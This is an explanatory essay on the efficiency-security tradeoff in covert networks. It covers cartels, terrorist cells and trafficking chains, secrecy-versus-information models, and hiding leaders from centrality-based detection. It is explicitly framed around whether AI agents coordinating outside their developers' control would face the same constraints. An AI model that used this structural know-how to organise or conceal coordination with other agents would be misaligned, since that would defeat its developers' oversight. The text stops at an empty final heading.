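# The efficiency-security tradeoff in covert criminal and conspiratorial networks, and whether it binds AI agent populations

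## What is the tradeoff between efficiency and security in a secret network?

A covert network is a group of people who cooperate while hiding their cooperation from the authorities, such as a price-fixing cartel, a drug trafficking ring or a terrorist cell. Its members must communicate to get anything done, but someone might notice, overhear or trace each contact. Criminologists call this the efficiency-security tradeoff. Efficiency means how quickly and reliably members can coordinate on their task. Security means how well the network avoids discovery and limits what one discovery reveals.

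Researchers developed the idea of this tradeoff for human networks. Whether it would also constrain AI agents that coordinated outside their developers' control depends on which parts of it come from human habits and which from simply having contacts.

### Five people, drawn in different ways

A network of five people, Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev and Eva, can be drawn with a dot for each person and a line, called a tie, between any two who deal with each other regularly. Researchers differ on what should count as a tie. Lindquist and Zenou (2019), in *Crime and Networks*, draw one when two people commit a crime together, but phone calls, payments and kinship can also be used.

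If all five people deal with one another, the drawing has ten lines, one for each pair. Removing every line that doesn't touch Ana leaves four, and Ben can then reach Eva only through Ana. Network researchers call this shape a star. Four lines could also form a chain, from Ana to Ben to Carla to Dev to Eva.

Four measures describe the differences. A member's degree is the number of ties they have. Density is the share of all possible ties that exist. Path length is the smallest number of ties a message must cross between two members, usually averaged over all pairs. Centralisation is the extent to which ties gather on a few members. On the scale in *Criminal networks* (Diviák, 2019), it is 0 when everyone has the same degree and 1 for a star.

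| | Everyone linked | Linked through Ana | Linked in a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Density | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Degree | 4 each | Ana 4, the others 1 | 2 in the middle, 1 at the ends |
| Centralisation | 0 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Average path length | 1 | 1.6 | 2 |

The star and the chain have the same density, but messages travel faster in the star, and Ana handles all of them. Betweenness measures positions like hers by the share of shortest paths between other members that run through a given person. People with high betweenness are called brokers, and they can have few ties. For example, someone who is the only link between two large groups may have a degree of just 2.

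Density can also mislead when comparing networks of different sizes. If fifty people each deal with four others, the density is 4/49, or about 0.08, although each person deals with as many people as Ben did when all five dealt with one another. Larger networks nearly always have lower density for this reason, so Diviák compares networks of different sizes by their average degree.

### Where the idea came from

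The usual statement of the tradeoff comes from the criminologists Morselli, Giguère and Petit, who wrote in 2007 that "criminal network participants face a consistent trade-off between organizing for efficiency or security". More ties between participants let them coordinate faster but also make the network easier to detect.

They also predicted that whether a network favours efficiency or security depends on its time-to-task, the time between its actions. Drug traffickers want quick and repeated returns, so they need frequent contact and should lean towards efficiency. Terrorists preparing a single attack can wait, and one discovery beforehand would ruin the whole plan, so they should lean towards security. Much of the later research tests this contrast.

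This worry is decades older than the network measures. In an essay on secrecy published in English in 1906, the sociologist Georg Simmel wrote that members of a secret society depend on one another's silence, which a careless moment can break. He described the Omladina, a Czech secret society that came to light in a trial in 1893. Its leaders were "thumbs", each with four "fingers" below him. Only the first thumb knew all the others, and a finger knew only his own small group. Simmel also wrote that hiding could weaken a group. Outside pressure drove the Waldenses, a medieval religious movement, underground in the thirteenth century. They could no longer hold regular assemblies, their branches drifted apart in doctrine, and the movement declined.

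Explicit versions of the tradeoff also appeared before 2007. Baker and Faulkner set concealment against efficiency in their 1993 study of price-fixing, and Milward and Raab in 2006 contrasted a network's capacity to act with its capacity to persist. Economists described the tradeoff in terms of information instead of ties. In Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model in *How to Organize Crime* (2006), spreading information widely through a criminal organisation helps its members cooperate but also exposes it more to law enforcement.

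Researchers have not settled which network structures are secure. *Dark network resilience in a hostile environment* (2015), a study of the Indonesian terrorist network around Noordin Top, reports that some scholars think concentration and density endanger a secret group, while others think the group needs them for control and solidarity, and that there is evidence on each side. Density can make a group more secure because its members can watch one another. If Ben, Carla and Dev all know one another, each can check on how the other two behave, a stranger finds it harder to join undetected, and a defector loses both friends. In *Strengths and vulnerabilities*, Crossley criticises early work in the field for tending to assume that the wish to avoid detection would produce particular structures, when real covert networks turned out to vary.

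Morselli and his co-authors described the tradeoff as a choice made by the network, but a network has no intentions, and few of its members can see the whole of it. Diviák points out that people may add ties for safety, preferring to work with friends of friends whom they trust. If everyone does this, their individual caution produces a dense cluster that is easier for police to see.

### Four routes to exposure

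Exposure is the discovery of a member, a tie or the whole network by someone who can act against it. It can happen in at least four ways, which depend on different quantities.

**A member informs.** Any member might go to the authorities out of fear, anger or conscience, or for a reward. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a 2% chance of informing in a given year, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of n members informs is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 10% for five members and 64% for fifty. The assumption of independence is doubtful, since a single quarrel may turn several members at once. Ties between members don't affect this calculation, but they do affect how much an informant can reveal. Ben can name four colleagues if everyone deals with everyone, but only Ana if the network is a star.

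**Someone intercepts a message.** This risk depends on the number of ties and the traffic they carry. The fully linked group has ten ties where someone could listen, and the star has four. But if every pair among the five exchanges one message, the fully linked group makes ten transmissions and the star makes sixteen, because each of the six pairs that do not include Ana must send its message across two ties. The star is therefore safer if each tie adds risk, but less safe if each transmission does.

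**A captured member leads to others.** Once police hold one member, that person's phone, habits or answers point to the next. An arrested member who agrees to testify is also an informant, but informants can start an investigation, while this route extends an existing one. The average number of people directly linked to a randomly arrested member is the network's average degree, which is 4 in the fully linked group and 1.6 in the star. But police can reach everyone in the star within two steps, because Ben leads to Ana and Ana leads to everyone else. *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) models how terrorist networks choose their structure in response to the authorities' resources and the legal limits on interrogation, which help determine how much a detainee gives away.

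**An outsider reports.** An outsider is a non-member the network deals with, such as a buyer, supplier or contractor. This risk grows with the number of such dealings, none of which appear in the drawing of the five. Lindquist and Zenou give the example of a thief who steals alone but sells to a fence, who sells to a customer. The thief then spends the money with a drug dealer. If we counted only ties between accomplices, we would wrongly conclude that no one could report him.

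Growth affects each source of exposure differently. It always adds potential informants, but its effect on the number of ties depends on how the new members connect. Fifty people with four ties each have 100 ties in total, while fifty people who all deal with one another have 1,225. The number of dealings with outsiders depends on the volume and kind of business, so a small group with many customers may have more such dealings than a large group with none.

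### Avoiding discovery and surviving a loss

Security is easily confused with resilience, which is a network's ability to keep working after it loses members or goods. *Criminal network security* divides resilience into how well a network's structure protects it from damage and how long the network takes to recover.

The five-person example shows that a network can be resilient without being secure. If police arrest Ben in the fully linked group, the other four can still reach one another directly. If they arrest Ana in the star, the other four have no contact at all. The fully linked group is therefore more resilient to losing one member, but it is also the group in which Ben could have named everybody. Its resilience helps only if Ben's arrest doesn't lead police to the others, which depends on the network's security.

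In the recent paper *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, Manzi and Calderoni modelled a drug trafficking organisation using evidence from a large police investigation in Naples. They simulated secure, efficient and intermediate versions over five years in which police arrested several members at a time, and tracked survival, membership and revenue. The efficient versions coped better when arrests were light. The secure versions gained a survival advantage as arrests became heavier, and when their lower exposure delayed the arrests.

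So a more secure organisation was not always more resilient, even within the same line of business. The advantage from delay deserves some caution because Manzi and Calderoni built the lower exposure of the secure versions into the model's rules. The simulation can therefore show the effects of being harder to find, but not whether real organisations of that type are harder to find.

### Why the evidence comes from networks that police caught

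Researchers cannot survey the members of a covert network, so nearly all the data come second-hand, from wiretaps, police files, court documents and press reports. Lindquist and Zenou describe a typical example, a network of the 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria, built from police records of who attended meetings with whom between 2006 and July 2010, when police arrested more than 160 people.

Such sources affect how the mapped network looks. Investigators look hardest at the people they already suspect, which can make a suspect seem more central than he was. Researchers usually record an unobserved tie as absent, although nobody has checked that the two people never spoke. The density of the network can also depend on the type of document. Diviák cites a comparison of wiretap records, arrest warrants and judicial documents on the same group of Italian mafiosi, in which the wiretaps gave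 the densest network. Where the researcher draws the boundary can also change what kind of group appears. In the case of the Toronto 18, a Canadian terrorist network, the 18 people charged were mostly its operational side, and its ideological side appeared only when researchers added 22 others who were never charged.

A more basic objection is that all these networks were discovered. If density leads to discovery, the files will over-represent dense networks and miss sparse ones that escaped notice. A sample of only discovered networks cannot by itself show how much any feature raises the chance of discovery. The method of investigation may also bias the files, since wiretaps find people who use telephones. Manzi and Calderoni note that most studies rely on a single static picture of a network that police had already disrupted, often drawn from one investigation.

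Diviák partly answers this problem by pointing out that success and failure are not fixed labels, because a network that ends in court may have met its goals for years beforehand. With dated records, a researcher can compare a network's good periods with its bad ones, as Morselli and Petit did for a drug trafficking ring over eleven points in time. This improves on a single snapshot and allows some study of how a network changes under pressure. But it still leaves out every network that police never found, and a researcher would need those cases to say how much safer a sparse network is than a dense one.

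## Which network shapes do the mathematical models recommend?

Mathematical models have recommended a fully linked group, a star, a ring, isolated pairs and a hierarchy, depending on their assumptions. Instead of relying on police files, the modeller assumes how authorities catch people and what each capture reveals, then calculates which structure would do best. Most of the calculations are simple enough to follow by hand, so readers can see which assumption produces which answer.

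### Scoring secrecy against information

Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, scored each possible network separately on secrecy and information, and looked for the one that best balanced them. Chuang and D'Orsogna (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Radicalization and Terrorism*, set out the formulas.

Take a network with n members and m ties. The authorities catch one member, and everyone is equally likely to be that person. The captured member then gives away each contact with probability p, independently of the others. Someone with d ties therefore exposes 1 + pd people on average, counting themselves, and the share of the network that stays hidden is (n − 1 − pd)/n. Every tie has two ends, so the members' degrees add up to 2m. Averaging the hidden share over all n possible captures gives

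secrecy = (n² − n − 2pm)/n²

The information score depends on how far messages have to travel:

information = n(n − 1)/(sum of distances over all ordered pairs)

"Ordered" means that Ana-to-Ben and Ben-to-Ana both count. There are n(n − 1) such pairs, so the formula is 1 divided by the average path length. It equals 1 when everyone deals directly with everyone else, and 0 when some members can't reach others.

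The network's overall score is secrecy multiplied by information, a formula that comes from bargaining theory. *Terrorist Network* (Nasution and Elfida, 2013) describes two people negotiating over the network's structure, one responsible for secrecy and the other for information. The mathematician John Nash showed that, under certain fairness conditions, two such bargainers should choose the option with the largest product of their gains.

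In the earlier five-person example, if p is 0.2, secrecy is (25 − 5 − 4)/25 = 0.64 in the fully linked group, which has ten ties, and (25 − 5 − 1.6)/25 = 0.736 in the star, which has four. The star's information score is 1/1.6, or 0.625.

| | Secrecy | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully linked, p = 0.2 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Star, p = 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Fully linked, p = 0.8 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 |
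| Star, p = 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.34 |

The fully linked group does better when captured members give away few of their contacts, and the star does better when they give away most of them. The chain never beats the star, because it has the same secrecy and a lower information score.

### Why the answer flips at one half

As p varies, the five-person scores are 0.8(1 − p) for the fully linked group and 0.5 − 0.2p for the star. Both scores are 0.4 when p is 1/2. Lindelauf and colleagues found that, among all networks in which everyone can reach everyone, the same two shapes are best for any number of members. Nasution and Elfida state that the fully linked network is best for p up to 1/2, and the star from 1/2 upwards.

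A short argument shows why. Two members with a tie are at distance 1, and any other two are at distance 2 or more. If N stands for n(n − 1), the distances must therefore add up to at least 2N − 2m, and the score can be at most

(N/n²) × (N − 2pm)/(2N − 2m)

At p = 1/2 the second fraction equals 1/2 for any number of ties m. For smaller p it rises with m, so every added tie helps. For larger p it falls as m rises, so the best network has the fewest ties that still connect everybody, which is n − 1. No two members are more than two steps apart in either the fully linked network or the star, so both reach this upper limit.

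The best network therefore switches directly from every possible tie to the minimum as p passes one half. The switch comes at one half only because secrecy and information count equally. For a group of five, squaring the secrecy part of the score to give it more weight would make the star score higher than the fully linked network once p passes about 0.31. Lindelauf and colleagues also show that the best structures change when the two aims have unequal weight.

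### A hundred members

With a hundred members and p still at 0.2, each member of a fully linked network has 99 contacts, so one capture exposes 1 + 0.2 × 99 = 20.8 people on average. In a star of a hundred, the average is only 1.4, but catching the centre exposes 20.8 people while catching someone at the edge exposes 1.2.

The fully linked network still scores higher in the model than the star, at 0.79 against 0.50. Its score has risen from 0.64 at five members, although a capture now exposes 20.8 people instead of 1.8. The score rose because the model measures the share of the network that stays hidden, and the exposed share has fallen from 36% to about 21%.

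The model assumes exactly one capture, however many members there are, so it doesn't show that growth makes a dense network safer. If each member carried a fixed risk of capture, a network of a hundred would suffer, on average, twenty times as many captures as a network of five. The information score also overrates large networks. In a star of a hundred members, the centre has to relay messages for 4,851 of the 4,950 pairs, but the formula counts each of these pairs as two steps apart, however busy the centre is.

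The calculation also stops after one round of exposure. Suppose instead that police catch everyone a captive names, and that each new captive gives away contacts with the same probability. In the fully linked network of a hundred, the first 20 people named would name others, and police would almost certainly reach everyone. In the star, the expected number of people caught rises from 1.4 to about 5.3. The case for the fully linked network at low p depends heavily on investigations ending early.

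*Optimizing topological cascade resilience based on the structure of terrorist networks* (2009) compares networks made of cells with different internal structures, scoring each network on efficiency and on how well it limits a cascade of captures. Cells built as stars usually do best. Fully linked cells do better only when the score gives very little weight to limiting the cascade. This is because efficiency falls slowly with distance, while the chance of a capture spreading falls fast. If a capture crosses each tie with probability 0.3, doubling the distance from one tie to two might halve efficiency, but it cuts the chance of spread from 0.3 to 0.09.

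### When central members are easier to catch

So far, everyone in the models has been equally likely to be caught. That assumption seems reasonable at the start of an investigation, when police know nothing about who matters. Later, someone with many contacts is more likely to turn up in other people's phone records.

Lindelauf and colleagues therefore tried a version in which a member with d ties, in a network of n members and m ties, is caught with probability (d + 1)/(2m + n). The documentation for *R/secrecy.R*, a software tool that computes these scores, explains the formula as a random walk. An investigator watches one person, then either stays with that person or moves to one of their d contacts, with all d + 1 options equally likely. In the long run, the investigator spends time on each member in proportion to d + 1. This version also assumes that a captured member gives away every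 contact.

In the five-person star, Ana's chance of being the one caught rises from 20% to 38% (5/13), and her capture exposes everyone, so the star's score drops from 0.30 to 0.23. In a ring, a chain with its ends joined, everybody has two ties, so nobody attracts extra attention. The ring's score stays at 0.27, the highest possible for a connected network of five. The fully linked group scores 0 because capturing anyone exposes everyone.

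A plain ring doesn't work for large groups, because messages in a ring of a hundred members cross about 25 ties on average. The best larger networks in the model keep the even spread of contacts but add shortcuts. Lindelauf and colleagues describe them as reinforced rings, with extra ties across the middle, and wheels, with a central member joined to the rim. If the information score depends on the longest path instead of the average path, windmill shapes, with small groups arranged around a centre, come close to the best.

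Cells improve a star network's score here, but partly because the model again assumes that exactly one person is caught. In a star of 100 people, that person is the centre 34% of the time. If the other 99 form eleven cells of nine, with everyone in a cell tied to one another and to the centre, the figure drops to 9% and the score rises from 0.33 to 0.43, because the new ties draw attention away from the centre. With the number of captures fixed, these ties shift risk between people without adding to it. Cells would look less attractive if each tie also made an investigation more likely to start.

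A follow-up study, *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption*, concludes that networks that balance secrecy and information well also hold up well when authorities remove the best-connected members. That can't be true of every network that scores well, because the star scores best when p is high and every member is equally likely to be captured, yet removing Ana, its centre, disconnects all the others.

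### Hiding one leader

These scores treat every member as equally valuable. *A Game of Hide and Seek in Networks* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2019) analyzes a game in which the most important outcome is whether the authorities find the leader. The leader designs a network of n people and picks a position in it. The authorities can see the whole network but don't know the leader's position. They inspect one person and catch the leader if he is that person or one of that person's contacts. Otherwise they remove the inspected person, and the leader keeps whatever part of the network is still connected to him.

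In a ring, each inspection covers three people, so the chance of capturing the leader is 3/n. A failed inspection removes the inspected person but leaves the other n − 1 connected. In a core-periphery network, half the members form a well-connected core, and each of the other half has a single tie to a different core member. The leader hides at random among the outer members. The authorities' best option is to inspect a core member, which also exposes one outer member, so the chance of capture is 2/n. But removing the core member cuts off that outer member, leaving n − 2 people connected.

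With ten members, the ring has a 30% chance of capture and leaves nine survivors, while the core-periphery network has a 20% chance and leaves eight. Bloch and colleagues proved that the best network either contains one of these two forms, possibly alongside some isolated people, or has no ties. Which form is better depends on how the network's value grows with its size. If value is proportional to the number of people still connected, the core-periphery network is always better. The ring can be better only if the last few members add more than a proportional share of the value. For example, if a ten-person network's value is the square of the number still connected, the ring is better as long as the penalty for the leader's capture is less than 55, on a scale where nine connected people are worth 81.

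Bloch and colleagues discuss earlier games in which a network can defend its members against attack. The best design in those games is often a star with all the defences at the centre. In their own game, nobody can be defended, and the leader stays away from the centre.

### Information as a hold over members

These models all treat a tie as a channel for messages, and none explains why members cooperate. In the 2006 model of Baccara and Bar-Isaac, the important links form when one member discloses something about himself to another, such as his identity, his whereabouts or incriminating evidence. The recipient can use this information to punish him if he stops cooperating. But if the authorities catch the recipient, they also catch the member who disclosed it.

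Members face the same choice over and over. Cooperating costs a member c and gives every member a benefit λ, including the one who cooperates. Since c is larger than λ, each would rather let the others do the work. Suppose that m others cooperate and that they will all stop for good if he defects. He saves c − λ now, but loses λm in benefits later. If someone holds information about him, he also suffers a punishment k in each later period. He will cooperate if

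δ ≥ (c − λ)/(λm + k)

where δ is how much he values the next period compared with this one.

In a group of ten members, with a cost of 4 and a benefit of 1, a member about whom nobody holds information has a k of 0 and cooperates when δ is at least 3/9, or about 0.33. With a punishment of 6, the threshold drops to 3/15, or 0.2. Disclosure therefore makes a difference only when δ is between 0.2 and 0.33, since more patient members cooperate without it and less patient ones defect despite it. Outside that range, the best structure has no links, because links would add risk without any benefit.

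Within that range, the answer depends on the chances of detection. If every member has the same chance α of being caught directly, disclosing information to one partner raises a member's risk by α(1 − α), the chance that the partner is caught directly and the member isn't. Each member who cooperates is worth λN − c to a group of N, which is 6 in the example. If the loss from being caught is b, disclosure is worthwhile when bα(1 − α) is below 6. At α = 0.25, b must be below 32.

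The best arrangement is then a set of separate pairs, with each partner holding information about the other. This follows from the assumption that one person can inflict the whole punishment, so a second person who knew the same secrets would add risk of detection without adding discipline. Real cells of four or ten people would need another explanation, such as a task that takes several people.

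When members' chances of detection differ, hierarchies appear in which those most likely to be caught disclose their secrets to those least likely to be. In an example by Baccara and Bar-Isaac, A and B each have a 1/4 chance of being caught, while C and D each have a higher chance, β. A and B should pair up. C could pair with D or disclose to the pair A and B. The chance that at least one of A and B is caught is 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16. If β is above 7/16, D is a riskier confidant than the pair, so C and D should both disclose to A and B.

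A hierarchy can also appear among identical members if only active members risk detection. This fits drug dealing, where police look for the deals. Suppose that each of four members is worth 1 when active but then has a 1/4 chance of being caught, and that the group loses 2 for each member caught. If one member holds information about the other three and stays inactive, he is never caught and never leads police to them. On average, the group gains 3 and loses 1.5 through direct arrests. Two active pairs would gain 4 but lose an average of 3.5, because each arrest also leads police to the partner. Baccara and Bar-Isaac leave the 1.5 out of their total for the hierarchy, but the hierarchy has the higher total either way.

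In their later paper on interrogation, Baccara and Bar-Isaac assume that the authorities extract information from a captive with probability γ instead of with certainty. If members are equally likely to be detected, pairs are then best when t > kγα(1 − α), where t is the benefit of a link and k is now the harm from losing a member. Otherwise, the best structure has no links. If the chances of detection are unequal, better interrogation can at first push more members out of the hierarchy and into pairs without reducing cooperation. Members start to drop their links only at higher values of γ.

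Separate pairs would score zero in the model of Lindelauf and colleagues, because people in different pairs could never exchange a message. This doesn't contradict Baccara and Bar-Isaac's result, because the first model is about who talks to whom and the second is about who can betray whom. Baccara and Bar-Isaac point out that people can plan and communicate under code names without knowing who the others are, so the two networks may look nothing alike. Researchers who test either theory on police data need to decide which network they have measured.

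### Longer chains earn more and break in more places

Trafficking organisations have less freedom to choose their shape, because goods have to travel from a source to a market. Bac, in *Crime Chains*, models one as a line that starts with a source, such as a drug grower or a recruiter of victims, and continues through the agents who move and sell what the source supplies. Each agent earns money only if the source and everyone in between are still working. The authorities can catch any member of the line directly, and a captured member may lead them to its neighbours on either side.

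Suppose the source and each agent have a 10% chance of direct detection, and nobody leads police to anyone else. The first agent earns money with probability 0.9², or 81%, since both he and the source must escape. The tenth earns with probability 0.9¹¹, or 31%, since the source and all ten agents must escape. Each added agent raises expected earnings, but by less than the one before.

Now suppose that one capture always leads to all the others. A chain with k agents earns money only if nobody is caught, so its expected income is k × 0.9ᵏ⁺¹ times what one agent can earn. That is 3.1 for a chain of ten and 2.2 for a chain of twenty. Adding agents beyond ten reduces expected income, even before counting any punishment, because each new agent might be caught and his capture would lead to everyone else's.

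In Bac's model, if the authorities put all their effort into the source, the agents face no direct risk and a new agent adds no new point of discovery. The risk to the source is then almost the same whatever the chain's length, so the chain either doesn't form or grows as large as it can. If the authorities target the agents instead, each new agent adds risk and the chain stays shorter. For a chain of fixed length, the authorities do best by spending their whole budget on either the source or the agents. Targeting the agents tends to be better when one capture easily leads to others and the budget is small.

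So in this model, a network's growth limits itself only where the authorities can find the people it adds. The model leaves out details that might matter, such as alternative routes around a captured unit. It also assumes that police can target the agents as a group but not individually.

### Who designs the network?

Nearly all of this work assumes that someone chooses the structure for the good of the whole group, but members may not want the positions they are given. In the five-person star at p = 0.8, Ana, at the center, is exposed if police catch her or if a captured contact names her. Her probability of exposure is 0.84, compared with 0.36 for each of the others. If everyone were linked, all five would face 0.84. The star therefore lowers the risk for the other four but not for Ana, who would need some other reason to accept her position, such as money or power.

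Baccara and Bar-Isaac deal with this by assuming that members settle on the most efficient arrangement available. They show that members could sustain it if everyone threatened to stop cooperating whenever someone failed to disclose as agreed. But an outcome where nobody cooperates is also stable in their model, and the model doesn't explain how a group would reach the better one. In the later paper, they suggest that an outsider might build the structure, and mention an al-Qaeda strategist who recommended something similar.

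The planner also needs to know p, which depends on how good the investigators are and how firmly captives stay silent. If five people all link to one another because they expect a p of 0.2 and the true value is 0.8, they score 0.16, when a star would have scored 0.34. If they form a star because they expect 0.8 and the true value is 0.2, they lose proportionally less, scoring 0.46 instead of 0.64. That mistake is also easier to correct, because members can add ties later but can't forget the names and faces they already know. Chuang and D'Orsogna describe research on terrorist cells suggesting that rearranging ties takes so much time and effort that groups do it only under threat of detection.

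Real ties also differ in risk. A weekly meeting to hand over explosives is more dangerous than a phone call between cousins. In an extension that Chuang and D'Orsogna describe, one pair of members has an especially risky tie, and the best network keeps that pair as poorly connected to everyone else as possible. Two networks with the same number of ties may therefore face very different risks, depending on whether the dangerous dealings take place at the center or the edge.

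The models also make different assumptions about a network's members. The calculation by Lindelauf and colleagues would apply to anything that sends messages along ties and can reveal its contacts when caught. Baccara and Bar-Isaac's argument assumes that members care about the future and have something to lose. An AI agent could easily satisfy the first set of assumptions without satisfying the second.

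### How hard is it to compute a good hiding place?

Even a planner with full control might struggle to find the best arrangement. Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2017), in *On the Construction of Covert Networks*, considered leaders who know that police rank suspects by centrality and who want a certain number of followers to rank above them. The leaders need their existing ties, so they can only add ties between followers, up to a fixed number.

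Hiding leaders by adding ties between followers is an NP-complete problem, even if police simply count each person's ties. This means that anyone can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Each new tie between followers makes both look more important, but the problem is hard because the number of new ties is limited. Suppose that k followers must each gain k − 1 ties and the leaders can add only k(k − 1)/2 in total. Every new tie must then join two of those followers, so the leaders have to find k followers with no existing ties to one another. Finding such a group in a large network is a well-known hard problem. Waniek and colleagues proved that hiding leaders is also NP-complete when police use closeness, which ranks people by their average distance to everyone else.

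That worst-case result offers investigators little protection. Dey and Medya (2019), in *Covert Networks*, showed that when police look for leaders by counting ties, the problem becomes easy if no leader has more than a fixed number of ties. They also found a fast method that never adds more than twice as many ties as necessary, and on artificial networks it nearly always came close to the minimum.

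Dey and Medya also examined core centrality, which scores a person by the most tightly knit group they belong to. Someone scores 3, for example, if they are in a group where everyone has at least three ties to the others, but in no group where everyone has at least four. With this measure, the leaders' problem is NP-complete even when every leader scores only 3. No fast method can guarantee to stay within a fixed multiple of the fewest ties needed, unless all NP-complete problems have fast solutions. Leaders could therefore usually find a way to hide from police who simply count ties, but they have no such guarantee if police use a measure that also takes account of their contacts' ties.

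## What did price-fixing conspiracies show?

The sociologists Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner compared three real secret networks sixteen years before Lindelauf and colleagues published their scores for secrecy and information. All three were price-fixing cartels, groups of firms that secretly agreed on what to charge when they should have been competing. Cartels are useful for studying the tradeoff because their members have to keep exchanging prices, bids and sales figures for as long as the agreement lasts. Authorities that catch a cartel also often produce a long account of who met whom.

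### The electrical conspiracies of the 1950s

In the 1950s, General Electric, Westinghouse and other American makers of heavy electrical equipment secretly decided who would win contracts and at what price. They took turns submitting the lowest bid. The Ohio Attorney General's *The Legal Side of the Moon* (2017) recounts that the phases of the moon determined whose turn it was for some government contracts. This meant the firms did not have to talk before every bid. Time's *Corporations* reported that the conspiracy affected almost every dam and power generator built in the United States. According to Geis's *White Collar Crime*, the defendants, who included several vice-presidents of the two largest companies, appeared in court in Philadelphia on February 6, 1961. The judge fined 29 companies a total of $1,787,000 and individuals between $1,000 and $12,500. He sent several executives to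 jail for 30 days and gave 21 others suspended sentences. According to Time, he also said that the "highest echelons" of each company bore a grave responsibility, although the government could not get enough evidence against them.

### Why the turbine network was a surprise

Baker and Faulkner (1993), in *The Social Organization of Conspiracy*, used sworn testimony to work out who had talked directly to whom in three of these conspiracies. They covered switchgear (the switches and circuit breakers that control power lines), transformers and turbines.

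Their expectations came from laboratory studies of small groups. In a typical experiment, five people sat apart and solved a problem by passing notes, but each could write only to certain others. On simple problems, a star network worked well, because everyone sent their information to one person at the centre, who sent back the answer. On harder problems, the person at the centre had too much to handle, and groups with more evenly spread links did better.

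Switchgear and transformers were fairly standard products with regular orders. Manufacturers built large turbines to order, so agreeing on a price required much more information. If the conspirators had organised for efficiency, the switchgear and transformer networks should have been centralised and the turbine network decentralised.

Baker and Faulkner found the reverse. According to the summary of their results in OpenScienceASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”*, the turbine conspiracy had the most centralised network of the three. The other two were decentralised and had two tiers, with a buffer between senior executives and the people below them. Baker and Faulkner concluded that the need for concealment had shaped these networks more than the need for efficiency did.

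The amount of information still mattered, since it distinguished turbines from the other two products. Senior executives could leave regular bids on standard products to their subordinates. Pricing turbines involved harder questions that a rota couldn't settle, and a few people at the centre dealt with them.

This conclusion depends on a failed prediction about efficiency, and other explanations would fit the same facts. Few people in any company have the authority to commit it to a price for a very expensive machine. That alone could have centralised the turbine network, even if nobody had considered concealment. Pressey, Vanharanta and Gilchrist (2014), in *Towards a typology of collusive industrial networks*, read the study as showing that the need for concealment leads to centralised networks, but the other two conspiracies had the same need for secrecy and were decentralised.

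Three cases can't settle the matter. Only one of them involved complex pricing, so anything else peculiar to turbines, such as the number of manufacturers, could have produced the same contrast. The three conspiracies also shared an industry, a decade, a legal system and some companies. Prosecutors caught all three, so Baker and Faulkner could not check whether a network organised for concealment was less likely to be discovered.

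### Who was found guilty

The comparison between individuals has more to go on, because each conspiracy involved many people. OpenScienceASAP lists four circumstances that raised a person's chance of a guilty verdict, in descending order of their effect:

1. having many direct contacts in the conspiracy
2. belonging to a decentralised conspiracy
3. being a top executive in the centralised conspiracy, turbines
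4. being a middle manager

The first is easy to explain, since everyone a conspirator has dealt with can later testify against him. The second and third together resemble the five-person star, which lowered the risk for everyone except Ana at the centre. The turbine conspiracy was likewise safer for most of its members, but its top executives lost that protection by taking part in the talks themselves. In switchgear and transformers, the buffer protected the top executives, while managers further down dealt with their counterparts at other firms and bore the risk. The concealment that Baker and Faulkner describe can therefore protect a network's leaders without protecting its other members.

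Baker and Faulkner also used a person's centrality, management level and company size, along with the structure of the network, to predict sentences and fines. Direct contacts predicted the verdict better than they predicted sentence length, unsurprisingly, because the jail terms were all 30 days and left little variation to explain.

Some of the link between having many contacts and being found guilty may come from the way the records were made. The testimony that shows who talked to whom is much the same kind of evidence that prosecutors needed. A manager named by many witnesses would appear to have many contacts and would also be easy to convict, while an equally busy manager whom nobody named would appear isolated and go free.

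*Crime by committee* (Faulkner, Cheney and colleagues, 2003), a follow-up study, returned to the electrical cartel of 1954 to 1959. According to *How a cartel operates* (Ponce and Roldán, 2017), the study's main result was that continuity and corporate authority strongly predicted how effective the conspiracy was. Both probably also made it less secure. If the same people keep dealing with one another, each can testify about more, and giving a meeting authority means bringing in senior people whom a buffer would otherwise protect.

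### The graphite electrode cartel

Ponce and Roldán studied a later cartel in graphite electrodes, the large carbon columns that carry current into furnaces for melting scrap steel. From about 1992 to 1998, the main producers divided up the world market and raised prices by around 45% on average. Ponce and Roldán used the European Commission's account of the case to list 21 people and 33 meetings.

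The chief executives held five meetings to set up the scheme and hold one another to it. General managers and sales managers worked out the details in others. At 14 more meetings, attended mostly by sales managers, firms compared prices and sales to check that nobody was cheating. These monitoring meetings account for 115 of the 187 recorded attendances, or about three-fifths, so most of the contact in this cartel went into checking that members kept an agreement they could not enforce in court.

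No one who attended the chief executives' group meetings attended a monitoring meeting. The chief executives of the two leading firms, UCAR and SGL, linked different parts of the network but stayed away from its most crowded gatherings. Ponce and Roldán call this a covert position. They assume that the authorities investigate each person with probability α, and that investigating anyone exposes everybody who attended a meeting with that person. If someone attends several meetings, with nⱼ people at meeting j, the chance of exposure is

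1 − (1 − α) × (1 − α)ⁿ¹⁻¹ × (1 − α)ⁿ²⁻¹ × …

with one term for each meeting. Suppose that α is 1%. Someone who attends a single meeting with one other person has a 2% chance of exposure. For a sales manager at 14 meetings of eight people, the formula gives 63%, but it counts the same colleagues afresh at every meeting. If the same seven people attended each time, the chance that the authorities would investigate at least one of the eight is only about 8%. The higher figure would make sense only if each meeting carried a separate risk, for example because it left its own hotel bills and travel records.

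Ponce and Roldán also give the network a density of 23.6% and compare it with 23.3%, 32.4% and 35.5% for the three electrical conspiracies. This comparison can't show whether the graphite cartel was more or less tightly connected than the earlier ones, because the figures measure different things. The electrical densities are the share of possible pairs of people who were in contact, while the graphite density is the share of possible attendances that took place, counting each person at each meeting. A single meeting of eight people puts 28 pairs in contact, which is 13% of the 210 possible pairs among 21 people, but it adds only eight of 693 possible attendances, or about 1%.

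The investigation began after a customer complained. Keeping the chief executives out of crowded meetings could not have prevented the complaint, because the customer was reacting to the cartel's effects on the market.

### Group meetings and private talks

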